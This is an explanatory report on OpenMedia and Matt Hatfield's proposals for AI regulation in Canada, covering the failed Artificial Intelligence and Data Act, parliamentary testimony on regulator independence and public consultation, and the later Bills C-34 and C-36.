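# Matt Hatfield's and OpenMedia's proposals for regulating AI in Canada

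## What AIDA would have done and what OpenMedia asked for instead

Matt Hatfield is the executive director of OpenMedia, a Canadian non-profit that organises internet users around privacy, access and surveillance. In 2023 and 2024 he and OpenMedia campaigned against the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the federal government's attempt at Canada's first general law on artificial intelligence. They still wanted AI regulated, but they asked Parliament to set the government's text aside, consult the public and then legislate, with a regulator outside the ministry that promotes the AI industry. Parliament never passed AIDA, but most of their proposals are corrections to it and are hard to follow without knowing the bill.

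AIDA was Part 3 of Bill C-27, which François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled on 16 June 2022. Part 1, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced PIPEDA, the private-sector privacy law from 2000. Part 2 would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the Library of Parliament's guide to the bill, trace the privacy parts back to Bill C-11, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. AIDA was new, and Champagne's ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), would have administered it.

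### What the bill contained

The bill, reproduced in the online AI law archive AGORA as *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), would have applied widely across the private sector. It defined an AI system as any technological system that processes data about human activities, at least partly on its own, to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. Anyone who designed, developed or made available such a system, or managed its operation, in the course of international or interprovincial trade would have been responsible for it.

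AIDA would have required everyone responsible for an AI system to assess whether it was a "high-impact system". Those responsible for high-impact systems had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, monitor whether those measures worked, and keep records. Whoever made the system available had to publish a plain-language description of its intended use, its outputs and the mitigation measures. Whoever operated it had to do the same for its actual use. If the system caused material harm, or was likely to, the responsible person had to notify the minister as soon as feasible. Firms that used anonymized data in AI work had a separate duty, whether or not the system was high-impact. The text did not require companies to get approval before releasing a system.

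AIDA's definition of "harm" covered only physical or psychological injury to an individual, damage to their property, or their economic loss. It excluded damage that shows up only across a group or a society. Sam Andrey of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, gave the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology the examples of election interference, environmental damage and collective harms to children.

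AIDA separately defined "biased output" as content or a decision, recommendation or prediction that treats an individual adversely, "without justification", on a ground of discrimination prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act. The definition excluded outputs whose purpose and effect were to reduce a group's disadvantage.

Much of this was not yet defined. The bill described a high-impact system as one that met criteria "established in regulations", which nobody had written. Cabinet would also decide later what could justify a biased output, what counted as material harm, what form mitigation measures had to take and who was qualified to audit. In the law journal article *Regulating AI in Canada*, Scassa calls the bill "challenging to fully understand" for this reason. Charland and colleagues note that the bill used the term "serious harm" without defining it.

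The maximum fines, by contrast, were in the bill. A company that breached its duties faced up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, on indictment, the heavier of Canada's two criminal procedures. On summary conviction the ceiling was $5 million or 2%. A company could escape by proving due diligence. A second set of offences carried up to $25 million or 5%, and for individuals up to five years less a day in prison. These covered three kinds of conduct:

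- possessing or using personal information for AI work while knowing or believing that it came from an offence;
- releasing a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that, where the harm then followed;
- releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss, where the loss then followed.

Cabinet could add a scheme of administrative penalties by regulation.

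AIDA would have put the minister in charge of enforcement. The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit at the company's expense, required changes after the audit, and shut down a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also have named a senior official of the same ministry as AI and Data Commissioner and delegated any of these powers to them, but not the power to make regulations. The appointment was optional under the bill's wording ("may"), so a minister could have left the post empty.

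AIDA did not apply to federal government institutions. It also exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment (the signals intelligence agency). Cabinet could add other departments and agencies to that list. The second exemption also applied to private companies. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that a firm could build tools for these agencies without any assessment for harm or bias.

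### From second reading to the end of the session

The House of Commons approved the bill at second reading on 24 April 2023 and sent it to the industry committee. OpenMedia filed its written brief on 3 May. Hearings began in late September, and Hatfield testified on 2 November.

Champagne had promised substantial changes to AIDA, but in October he gave the committee only a description of them, according to *Bill C-27* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken. The wording arrived on 28 November, almost four weeks after Hatfield testified. In the covering letter, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) grouped the amendments into five areas: high-impact systems, international alignment, obligations along the AI value chain, general-purpose systems, and the role of the commissioner.

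The amendments changed the bill considerably. OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (2024) later printed many of the amended clauses beside counter-proposals from a coalition that included OpenMedia. A schedule now listed high-impact uses, among them AI that helps police exercise their powers. Before a general-purpose system first went on the market, its provider would have had to assess the adverse impacts of foreseeable uses and test measures to mitigate them. The commissioner could conduct audits directly but remained an official of the minister's department.

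Ryan Williams, a Conservative member of the committee, asked the witnesses to rate AIDA from one (terrible) to ten (good) after the minister had already said he would change the text. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #94 for Industry, Science and Technology* records their answers. McSorley gave it a two. Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association first said "south of five", then two. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada said one, or "generously" one and a half. John Lawford, answering for himself and a colleague at the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, gave a one from each of them, "so two". Andrey, who thought the bill was well intended, said maybe a three.

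Hatfield rated AIDA "between a three and an undeciphered symbol" because nobody yet knew what the final version would be. He said it would have been "a great start" as a white paper to build a consultation around, but he could not rate it positively at the speed it was moving. Low marks were to be expected from a panel of civil society critics with nobody from industry. Unlike the other panelists' answers, Hatfield's was mostly about process, and he said he could not judge the substance without the missing text.

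Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022), the official record of the bill, lists 34 committee meetings, the last on 26 September 2024. The bill was still in committee when it died at the end of the session on 6 January 2025. A later privacy bill, Bill C-36, is at second reading, according to the Parliament of Canada.

### Hatfield's requests

In his opening statement Hatfield treated the two halves of Bill C-27 very differently. He wanted the privacy half passed, with its loopholes closed. The AI half he called "frankly undercooked". His first choice was for the committee to split AIDA off from the rest of the bill and return it for full public consultation. If the committee lacked the power to do that, he asked for three things, in this order:

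1. The AI commissioner should report directly to Parliament and not to ISED.
2. The commissioner should report to Parliament every year on how AIDA was performing and what gaps had come to light.
3. Parliament should have to review AIDA within two years of Bill C-27 taking effect, and decide whether to amend or replace it.

He made the first proposal because he thought a ministry with a mandate to sponsor AI would be tempted to overlook bad practice. The other two would provide opportunities to find mistakes, on the assumption that a hurried law will contain some. The 2022 text included neither of these two.

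Champagne's amendments partly met the second request. They required the commissioner to publish a yearly report on the Act's administration and enforcement on a website, but included no duty to table it in Parliament or to look for gaps. The third request's timing is flawed because AIDA's provisions would have come into force on whatever days cabinet chose, possibly well after the rest of Bill C-27. A two-year period that started with the bill could have ended before companies had any AI duties to review.

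Hatfield's statement did not specify who would appoint a commissioner answerable to Parliament, or what powers and budget the office would need. In *Canada must regulate AI right, not first* (2023), OpenMedia summarized the testimony in milder terms, asking only that regulating AI not become the "exclusive job" of the innovation ministry. That wording would allow the ministry to share the role.

### OpenMedia's brief and the report it endorsed

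OpenMedia's *Submission to INDU Committee Study of Bill C-27* (2023), written six months earlier, covers AI in even less detail. Nearly all of its 21 pages are about privacy and the proposed tribunal. The part on AIDA takes up little more than a page and develops two objections: the government had not consulted before drafting the bill, and the bill created no independent regulator. OpenMedia thought the consultation should consider whether that regulator should be an existing body or a new one. In the brief, OpenMedia asked Parliament to remove AIDA and proposed no fallback. The request for a commissioner who reports to Parliament first appears in Hatfield's testimony.

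On AIDA's other problems, OpenMedia said it was "in agreement" with *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), a joint report by researchers at Toronto Metropolitan, McGill and Princeton universities. The report has five findings.

The researchers found that AIDA had come as a surprise. They knew of one consultation, with the government's own AI advisory council, and could find no public record of it. They asked ISED to consult formally, including with groups that represent marginalised communities, and to publish its analysis of how the bill would affect those communities.

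Tessono and colleagues' second finding, on oversight, goes further than OpenMedia's brief. They objected to a commissioner who depends on the minister, and they also criticised the audit rules, which would have let a company audit itself or choose and pay its auditor. They cited a two-year study in which environmental audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm under audit. Although this evidence comes from another field, an auditor paid by an AI company has the same incentive to please its client. They offered three options for an independent body: give the Privacy Commissioner regulatory powers over AI, create a new tribunal for AIDA, or extend the privacy tribunal in Bill C-27 to cover AI.

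The third finding is that AIDA should bind government institutions. The researchers pointed to the federal police's unlawful use of Clearview AI's face recognition service and to the defence department's use of two AI-driven hiring services. The fourth is that the CPPA and AIDA used different definitions. The CPPA regulated "automated decision systems" that assist or replace human judgment, while AIDA regulated "artificial intelligence systems". The CPPA would not cover a system that made a kind of decision no human had ever made, and a person's remedies could depend on which definition a product fit.

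Last, the researchers found that the bill treated human rights too narrowly, since it mostly required keeping records and mitigating and disclosing risks. They proposed banning certain uses, such as social scoring by the state and, with few exceptions, using facial recognition to identify people in public places. They also wanted rights to object to automated processing and to appeal automated decisions, and strong default protection for children.

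The brief endorses the report's account of AIDA's "significant shortcomings", but OpenMedia may not support every remedy the report proposes. The two documents conflict on one point, the privacy tribunal, which OpenMedia wanted scrapped and the researchers' third route would have enlarged.

The fullest statement came on 1 March 2024, in a coalition's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*. OpenMedia signed it with two other organisations and six individuals, who included Christelle Tessono, first author of the joint report, but not Hatfield. The signatories still wanted AIDA split off and sent to consultation, and offered amendments only in case the committee went ahead with it. Hatfield's three fallback requests appear in the package as draft clauses: a commissioner who is an independent officer of Parliament, an annual report to both Houses, and a committee review that starts within one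 year instead of two and recurs every three years. The package also covers matters on which the 2023 brief had only endorsed others' positions, such as the definition of harm and the national security exemption. It is OpenMedia's only submission on AIDA with legislative wording for the AI rules themselves, and the coalition proposed that wording jointly.

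## A regulator independent of the innovation ministry

Hatfield wanted the AI commissioner to answer to Parliament because he thought ISED would be strongly tempted to "look the other way on shady practices", as he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology.

### The conflict of interest

The argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith. A minister who has promised investment and jobs from AI gets credit when companies build in Canada and hears complaints when an audit delays a product. Under AIDA, the same minister would have decided whether to order the audit. Most of these decisions were discretionary, and a decision not to act leaves little record, so outsiders would have had trouble telling whether companies were behaving well or the regulator was being lenient.

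Hatfield also feared that Canada would become an "AI dumping ground" for practices that the United States and the EU do not permit, and he suspected that ISED was rushing the bill to ensure that outcome. He based this suspicion mainly on the government's haste. The case for an independent commissioner does not depend on ISED's motives.

Keeping regulation inside a ministry has advantages. Officials there know the industry, new rules are easier to adjust when the people who enforce them work beside the people who write them, and a minister has to answer questions in the House of Commons. These advantages matter more for writing rules than for deciding whether a particular company broke them, and Hatfield's proposal dealt only with the second. Cabinet would still have defined what counted as a high-impact system, even if the commissioner enforcing the rules reported to Parliament.

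In its 2023 brief, OpenMedia modelled its proposal for an independent AI regulator on privacy law. Parliament gave the Privacy Commissioner the job of policing how government departments and companies handle personal information, instead of leaving departments to the Minister of Justice and companies to the ISED minister. OpenMedia saw no reason to treat AI differently. It left the choice between an existing body and a new one to consultation, and noted that the government's Digital Charter, a 2019 statement of principles, had mentioned a new Data Commissioner.

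### Testing four regulators

A regulator can be independent in some respects but not others. It matters who appoints and removes its head, because people who can lose their jobs over a decision have a reason to avoid it. The reporting line determines who hears about problems first. A government that cannot give a regulator orders may still be able to weaken it by cutting its budget. Independence also depends on who can open an investigation and whether the public can complain, since complaints bring in cases the regulator might not have looked for.

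The table applies these tests to four bodies. It uses AIDA's 2022 text, the Privacy Act and PIPEDA for the Privacy Commissioner, and the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an online safety bill, would create a commission. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) would rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and add privacy to its work.

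| Test | AIDA's AI and Data Commissioner | Privacy Commissioner | EU AI Act enforcers | Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Minister may name a senior official of the same ministry | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders and with the approval of both Houses; seven-year term | National authorities: each member state decides. AI Office: European Commission | Cabinet alone; five members, renewable terms of up to five years |
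| Removal | No fixed term or protection | Cabinet, for cause, after both Houses ask for it | National authorities: national law. AI Office: European Commission | Cabinet alone, for cause |
| Reports to | Minister | Parliament | National authorities: yearly report to the European Commission on banned uses. AI Office: European Commission | A minister chosen by cabinet, who must table the annual report in Parliament |
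| Funding | No separate budget | Money voted by Parliament | National authorities: member states, which must provide adequate resources. AI Office: European Commission's budget | Public money; cabinet may also charge online services for the cost of online safety work |
| Who can open an investigation | Minister or the minister's delegate | The Commissioner | National authorities, and the AI Office for general-purpose models | For privacy, the member whom cabinet designates as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner |
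| Public complaints | No | Yes | National authorities: yes. AI Office: only from companies that build on a model | Yes for privacy and for two kinds of harmful content |

AIDA's commissioner fails every test, and Champagne's amendments would have left the post inside the ministry.

The Privacy Commissioner has the best protection in Canada, since a government cannot appoint or remove a commissioner without the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The law also ties the Commissioner's salary to that of a Federal Court judge, whereas cabinet would set the pay of the new commission's members. But the Commissioner has weak powers over companies and, under PIPEDA, can investigate and recommend changes but must go to court to force a company to make them. An independent AI regulator would need enforcement powers as well as job security, but Hatfield's testimony dealt mainly with whom the regulator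 should report to.

### The EU's mixed example

The EU AI Act only partly supports OpenMedia's position. It requires the national authorities that supervise most AI systems to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". But it lets each government decide which body will be the authority and who runs it, so a member state could choose an agency close to its economics ministry.

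The Act comes closest to OpenMedia's ideal in its stricter rules for AI used in policing, border control and the courts. Member states must assign supervision of high-risk systems in these areas to their data protection authorities, or to bodies that meet the same conditions of independence.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different uses, through its AI Office. The office belongs to the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, which also runs programmes to promote European AI. That is close to the arrangement Hatfield objected to at ISED, though the Commission takes no instructions from national governments and answers to the European Parliament, which can dismiss it as a whole. The Act gives the public a right to complain to national authorities, but only "downstream" companies, which build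 products on someone else's model, have a right to complain to the AI Office about that model.

OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, part of its 2026 campaign, cites a different European law for comparison, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under this EU privacy law, supervisory authorities must be free from outside influence and may not take instructions from anyone, including their own governments. The comparison is fair for a privacy bill but would be a poor one for AI regulation as a whole, because the EU chose a weaker standard for most national AI authorities and made its own executive responsible for supervising the most powerful models.

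### Other critics of ministerial control

Hatfield was one of several witnesses on 2 November 2023 who objected to the commissioner's lack of independence. McSorley told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the official would have "no independence to enforce" the Act. Even a fully independent commissioner would have had no authority over tools covered by the national security exemption, which was McSorley's other complaint.

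Andrey had the most detailed proposal. For much the same reason as Hatfield, he wanted a commissioner with sufficient resources, ideally appointed by Parliament. He also wanted the commissioner to be able to take complaints from individuals and conduct pre-emptive audits, two powers that Hatfield's statement left out. Under the bill, the minister needed reasonable grounds before launching an investigation, which Andrey called "a very high bar". Evidence is hard to collect when nobody outside the company has examined the system. The two powers would have made more difference to daily enforcement than a change in reporting line, because without them a commissioner has few ways to find violations.

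Andrey's second-best option was a regulator appointed by cabinet. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he said this would do "at a minimum", but called it "unacceptable" for an ISED official to be the regulator. He thought the same regulator could take on online harms, because two would be "a lot of digital regulators". The commission proposed in 2026 is fairly close to what he described, with cabinet appointments and one body for several digital laws.

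Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher at McGill University, warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Moving the commissioner out of the ministry would not solve this problem, which is different from the one Hatfield raised. An officer of Parliament can also be captured if the staff come from the industry and expect to return to it, or if companies are the regulator's only source of technical information. Public complaints and audits by people the company does not pay offer some protection against capture, much more than the appointment rules do.

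### Bill C-36 moves privacy enforcement

The dispute returned in June 2026, when the government, which had not revived AIDA, introduced a privacy bill, Bill C-36. The bill would take private-sector enforcement away from the Privacy Commissioner, the regulator OpenMedia had cited as a model three years earlier.

The commission would not be a general AI regulator. C-36 has no standalone AI statute, as the law firm Gowling WLG points out, although it has provisions on automated decision-making. C-34 would give the commission duties over chatbots that can simulate a human relationship. The commission would not oversee AI systems outside both categories, such as one that controls industrial machinery without using personal information. C-36 therefore tests how the government sets up an independent regulator, but it only partly meets the request for one on AI.

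According to the Department of Justice's *Bill C-36* (2026), a statement on the bill's effect on constitutional rights, Cabinet would designate one member of the commission as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. This member would take over complaint investigations and audits from the Privacy Commissioner, and could issue notices of contravention with proposed penalties and orders. Companies could ask the wider commission to review a notice, and could appeal certain decisions to the Federal Court.

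OpenMedia complains on its campaign page that enforcement would go to "a single member" of the commission. This is accurate for investigations, but in reviews the bill bars the commission from delegating the decision to the commissioner who brought the case. The Privacy Commissioner is also a single person, so who appoints the decision-makers matters more than how many there are.

OpenMedia supports much of the rest of C-36, including its stronger penalties, but wants Parliament to give the existing Commissioner the power to impose them. It believes privacy enforcement has been weak because the Commissioner's powers were weak, and that the bill would strengthen those powers while removing the person best placed to use them.

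OpenMedia (2026) applied the argument to AI again in a submission to the federal consultation on AI transparency on 23 September. It said that rights-based regulation needs "a strong and independent regulator", and objected to giving enforcement to a body it described as part of a ministry whose main interest is promoting AI investment. It defended the Privacy Commissioner's role in enforcing privacy rights where AI is involved, which is a narrower position than asking for the Commissioner to regulate all AI.

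### Whether the commission reports to the AI minister

The campaign claims that the commission "reports directly to" Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, whose job includes attracting foreign investors. The letter OpenMedia drafted for supporters to send to their MPs uses the looser wording "reports to Cabinet and the AI Minister". Neither bill says that the commission reports to the minister.

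Under Bill C-34, the commission sends its annual report to the minister cabinet designates. That minister must table it in both Houses within 15 sitting days and give a copy to any other minister whose law the commission enforces. C-34 also adds the commission to a schedule of the Financial Administration Act, which names the Minister of Canadian Heritage as the minister responsible for it for financial purposes. C-36 changes the commission's name in that schedule but keeps the same minister.

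The new privacy act has its own responsible minister, who would be the Minister of Industry, the head of ISED, unless cabinet designated someone else. Solomon tabled Bill C-36, and cabinet could designate him under either law. OpenMedia's claim is therefore a plausible prediction, but it treats a decision that cabinet has yet to make as already settled by the bill. The September submission has a similar problem. The commission would be a separate body with its own chair and staff, not a branch of a ministry.

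The minister responsible for the privacy act would still have some influence over the commission's work:

- The minister could request guidance for companies and research on privacy.
- The commission would have to consult the minister when it develops guidance on how it handles complaints, audits and penalties.
- The minister would write the regulations on codes of practice and certification programs.

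The last power could affect individual complaints. If a company joined a certification program that the commission had approved under the minister's criteria, the commissioner could decline to investigate a complaint about an issue the program covers. A minister could therefore reduce the number of investigations by setting loose criteria, without contacting the commissioner. The bills' lists of provisions contain no power for a minister to tell the commission how to decide a case.

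OpenMedia has a stronger argument in section 77, which requires the commission to take into account "the importance of supporting economic growth, competition and innovation", along with trade obligations, the best interests of children, the sensitivity of the data and the purpose of the Act, which recognizes privacy as a fundamental right. Section 86 requires the same of the commissioner, who would run the investigations. OpenMedia says the regulator would have to weigh business interests before opening a case. That is an overstatement for complaints from the public, which the commissioner must investigate unless a listed exception applies, and economic growth is not a listed exception. The commissioner would have more room to weigh business interests when deciding whether to start a case without a complaint.

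Section 86 of C-36 also matters for Hatfield's original argument, because it would require the regulator to consider a version of the ministry's economic goals. If MPs handed enforcement back to the Privacy Commissioner but kept section 86's list, the Commissioner too would have to consider economic growth.

### The government's defence and the outside response

The government says that the commission would be independent, and that privacy and online safety overlap too much to separate. According to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026), officials gave the example of children's data, where rules on age-appropriate design concern both safety and privacy because they limit what platforms collect. The Privacy Commissioner would focus on how the federal government handles personal information.

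C-34 already addressed this overlap by requiring the online safety regulator to consult the Privacy Commissioner and to give reasons if it did not follow a recommendation. C-36 would repeal that duty. It would also split cases that the Privacy Commissioner can now handle alone, such as an investigation of both Clearview AI, the face recognition company, and the federal police who used its service. Under C-36, the commission would investigate the company and the Privacy Commissioner would investigate the police.

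Specialists have mostly focused on the same change. A commentary on privacylawyer.ca (2026) calls the new regulator the bill's most significant structural change. Antoine Guilmain, quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul*, describes a "super regulator" that is "much closer to the government" and says he is undecided about the bill. David Loukidelis, British Columbia's privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010, discussed the risks of the transfer in Law Bytes' *Episode 275*, whose title calls the transfer "unnecessarily risky policy". The podcast's host, University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist, has called the commission overloaded in the title of an article that OpenMedia's campaign cites.

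Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* reports praise from some experts and concern from others. Andrey's earlier case for a combined regulator is probably the best argument for the government's design, though he was comparing that regulator with an ISED official and would still have preferred a parliamentary appointment. In a statement, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada welcomed many of the bill's reforms, including stronger enforcement powers, and noted that the Commissioner's Office would lose its private-sector role.

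### Where the two bills stand

Bill C-34 is further along in Parliament than C-36, the privacy bill. In early November, the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings on C-34, starting in the week of 16 November, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). Marc Miller, its sponsoring minister, defended it before the committee in late November, and on 5 December MediaPolicy.ca still expected changes to the bill, in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) lists the privacy bill at second reading. As of the summer, that bill had completed only its introduction, on 15 June.

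OpenMedia has been trying to change the commission through both bills. Its *Fix Bill C-34* lists a more independent commission as its first demand and cites the Privacy Commissioner and the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, as models. The two models are very different. Cabinet appoints the CRTC's members without Parliament's approval and can remove them for cause, and C-34 already treats the new commission the same way. Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that OpenMedia repeated the demand before the heritage committee in November.

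C-36 cannot work without the commission that C-34 creates, but it also replaces C-34's section on appointing the commission's members. If the heritage committee amended C-34 to give Parliament a say in appointments, and both bills then passed with no change to C-36, C-36 would return the choice to cabinet.

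## Public consultation before legislation

Hatfield asked for an independent commissioner only as a fallback. His first request was for a full public consultation on AIDA.

### Hatfield's case for waiting

Hatfield told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 2 November 2023 that consultations are "really how we stress-test legislation" because they reveal different kinds of problems. He said that governments consult on most legislation and that he saw no good reason to have skipped consultation for AIDA.

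He also thought Canada was moving too early. That week Champagne was at the British government's AI safety summit, telling reporters that the risk was doing too little. Hatfield preferred the view of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who warned at the same event that governments had to understand AI far better to regulate it effectively, and that countries with AI industries had to develop their standards in close parallel. Hatfield argued that legislating first and alone would not give Canada the best protections and would make it an "AI dumping ground" for practices barred in the United States or the EU.

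Hatfield also argued that Canada should not rush to legislate, however powerful AI turned out to be. If generative AI, which produces text and images, was mostly hype, there was no urgency. If even a fraction of the promises were true, legislating without involving experts and other countries would be a "tremendous mistake". This argument leaves out older, less prominent systems, such as software that screens job applicants or matches faces for the police. These systems can harm people whether or not generative AI lives up to its promises, and delaying legislation leaves those people unprotected for longer.

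Hatfield had good reason to criticize the lack of consultation, as Tessono and colleagues had already done. Andrey told the same committee meeting that the bill's "surprise introduction" had made it hard for experts, industry and affected communities to engage with it.

Hatfield predicted that AIDA would make Canada a dumping ground, but he named no company or practice that it would have attracted. Canada had no general AI law, so even a weak one would have added some restrictions. Any harm from AIDA would have been less direct, through giving companies a legal seal of approval or letting Parliament treat the matter as closed. The second was quite likely, since PIPEDA dates from 2000 and is still in force. The comparison with the United States was weak because the United States had no general AI law either.

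Hatfield offered no document to support his suspicion about the ministry's motives, and a minister who simply wanted credit for acting early would have behaved the same way.

### The 2023 supporter survey

Hatfield cited a survey from earlier that year to show that OpenMedia's supporters also felt some urgency. He told the committee that almost 80% thought generative AI was "bigger than the smart phone" and that one in three thought it would be at least as big as the internet.

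The published results differ slightly. According to OpenMedia's *REPORTBACK*, 79.28% expected AI to change their lives as much as the smartphone did or more. Among Canadian respondents, 41.07% chose the comparison with the internet, as did 34.01% of Americans, so "one in three" understates the Canadian figure.

More than 90% of respondents in both countries wanted OpenMedia to campaign on AI, so they were not representative of the public. Someone who expects AI to change everything might well want a law quickly, so their answers are also little evidence of support for consultation. Speaking for OpenMedia, Hatfield estimated that AI's impact would fall somewhere between that of the smartphone and that of the internet, and admitted that this "could be untrue". The roughly 4,000 messages that supporters had sent in the preceding months, asking Parliament to take its time over AIDA, are better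 evidence of what they wanted.

### Whether hearings can replace consultation

Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member of the committee, gave the government's reply on 14 February 2024. The House of Commons' *Evidence of meeting #111 for Industry, Science and Technology* records that he cited 86 witnesses, 20 committee meetings, 59 written briefs, and over 300 meetings and consultations that the ministry had held on Bill C-27. He added that two years of consultation on the regulations would follow. Brad Vis, a Conservative, interrupted to say that the witnesses had called the consultation insufficient, not nonexistent.

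Jim Balsillie, former co-chief executive of the company that made the BlackBerry phone and founder of the Centre for Digital Rights, had come close to saying so that day, when he told the House of Commons committee that the government introduced AIDA "without any consultation with the public". He was referring to the period before June 2022, and Turnbull named no public consultation from then. Turnbull's figures also covered the privacy half of the bill, and he did not say how many of the meetings dealt with AI. Balsillie cited Andrew Clement, a University of Toronto professor, who had told the committee two weeks earlier that the government exaggerated its meetings and relied disproportionately on industry.

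Talks held after AIDA was tabled did change the bill, as Champagne's amendments show. But Hatfield and the other early witnesses had to testify before they could read the new wording. Some choices were also hard to reopen by then, because after second reading a committee may not amend a bill beyond the principle and scope the House has approved. Andrey wanted AI rules for government institutions too, but conceded that adding them to AIDA "would not be an easy amendment job".

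The promised consultation on regulations is the best part of the government's reply, because AIDA left so much to regulations. People could have used it to argue about how to define a high-impact system, but not about who enforced the rules or whether harm to groups counted, since the Act would already have settled both.

The EU consulted the public before proposing legislation, as Hatfield wanted Canada to do. The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and took public comments until June, receiving more than 1,200. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and member states then negotiated for about three years. Polsky, who called AIDA worse than the European approach, told the committee that the Europeans had given their rules "lots of consultation". Legislators still had to add specific rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations,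 because the 2021 proposal had none.

### From a restart to quick passage

Balsillie wanted a "complete restart" and said that ISED should not redraft AIDA alone. Hatfield did not say who should run the consultation or write the next version. This is a gap in his proposal, because a ministry with a conflict of interest over enforcement has the same conflict when it chooses the consultation questions. Balsillie asked for independent experts to prepare background reports first. He also warned that First Nations, whom the government had not consulted, would challenge the law in court.

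Thirty organizations and experts took much the same position in an open letter. *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation*, a release from McSorley's organization, ICLMG, summarizes their request that AIDA be split from the bill, put to full consultation and redrafted. Konikoff was open to scrapping AIDA or separating it from the bill, and wanted "fundamental rethinking" if neither happened. Andrey regretted the lack of consultation but focused on amendments.

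Alexandre Shee, an executive at a multinational AI company and incoming co-chair of a working group at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, instead told MPs to pass AIDA with significant amendments. He wanted companies to disclose how they collect and label training data, work that he said makes up 80% of AI development. Some of these workers are children, and he cited a 15-year-old in Pakistan whose tasks paid as little as one cent. Shee also invests in AI companies, but his amendments would have given them more duties. Another round of consultation would have meant a longer wait for the workers he described.

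### What the delay cost

The best argument against Hatfield's position is that AIDA died in January 2025, along with the privacy reform he wanted passed, and no general AI law has replaced it.

AI use grew quickly in the meantime. Andrey had put the share of Canadian businesses using AI at about 4% in 2023. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 19.2%, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's discussion paper *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026). The paper lists laws that already apply to AI, such as PIPEDA, the Canadian Human Rights Act and the Criminal Code, along with two recent acts against sexualized deepfakes and AI-enabled election misinformation. None of them requires companies across the private sector to look for and reduce risks in high-impact systems, as AIDA would have.

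The bills now in Parliament will not fill the gap soon. Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, thinks Bill C-36 is unlikely to improve transparency in automated decisions before 2030. Jenna Fung of OpenMedia, which had asked Parliament to remove AIDA, wrote in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that AIDA's death left Canada among the few G7 countries without a comprehensive AI framework. The United States and the United Kingdom had none either.

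The loss so far is smaller than these dates suggest, because most of AIDA could not have taken effect until its regulations were ready. On Turnbull's timetable, that would have been in about the spring of 2026 if Parliament had passed the bill in the spring of 2024. A few offences, such as knowingly using stolen personal information, needed no regulations and could have taken effect sooner.

Hatfield had also asked the committee to split the bill to protect its privacy half, which the committee never did. But he proposed no deadline for the consultation, and the government had only a minority of seats, so a bill sent back for public consultation might never have returned to Parliament. A fixed period of six months would have reduced that risk. The government could have avoided most of it by consulting before June 2022.

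### The 30-day sprint

The next large consultation, in October 2025, was about a national AI strategy rather than a bill. ISED put 26 questions to the public over 30 days, and a task force of 28 experts wrote 32 reports. Only three of the questions came under safety and public trust, although one of them was about what regulations Canada needed. Another was about what support would make Canadian AI companies "own the podium".

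In a letter to Solomon on 5 November, OpenMedia (2025) said that it and many partners were boycotting the "biased questions" of an "anonymous, opaque" process. It instead sent recommendations based on a survey of its supporters and asked for a broad public consultation to begin immediately.

OpenMedia had also signed an open letter, which the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association published as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*. The signatories, over 160 by Fung's count, asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey. They wrote that AIDA's consultation had been "similarly flawed" and declined to take part in another.

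The government did not extend the public deadline. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources, and wonders how many more submissions a longer process would have attracted. The boycott left the questionnaire to people with fewer objections to it, but critics could still take part because ISED accepted close to 300 papers and letters that did not answer its questions.

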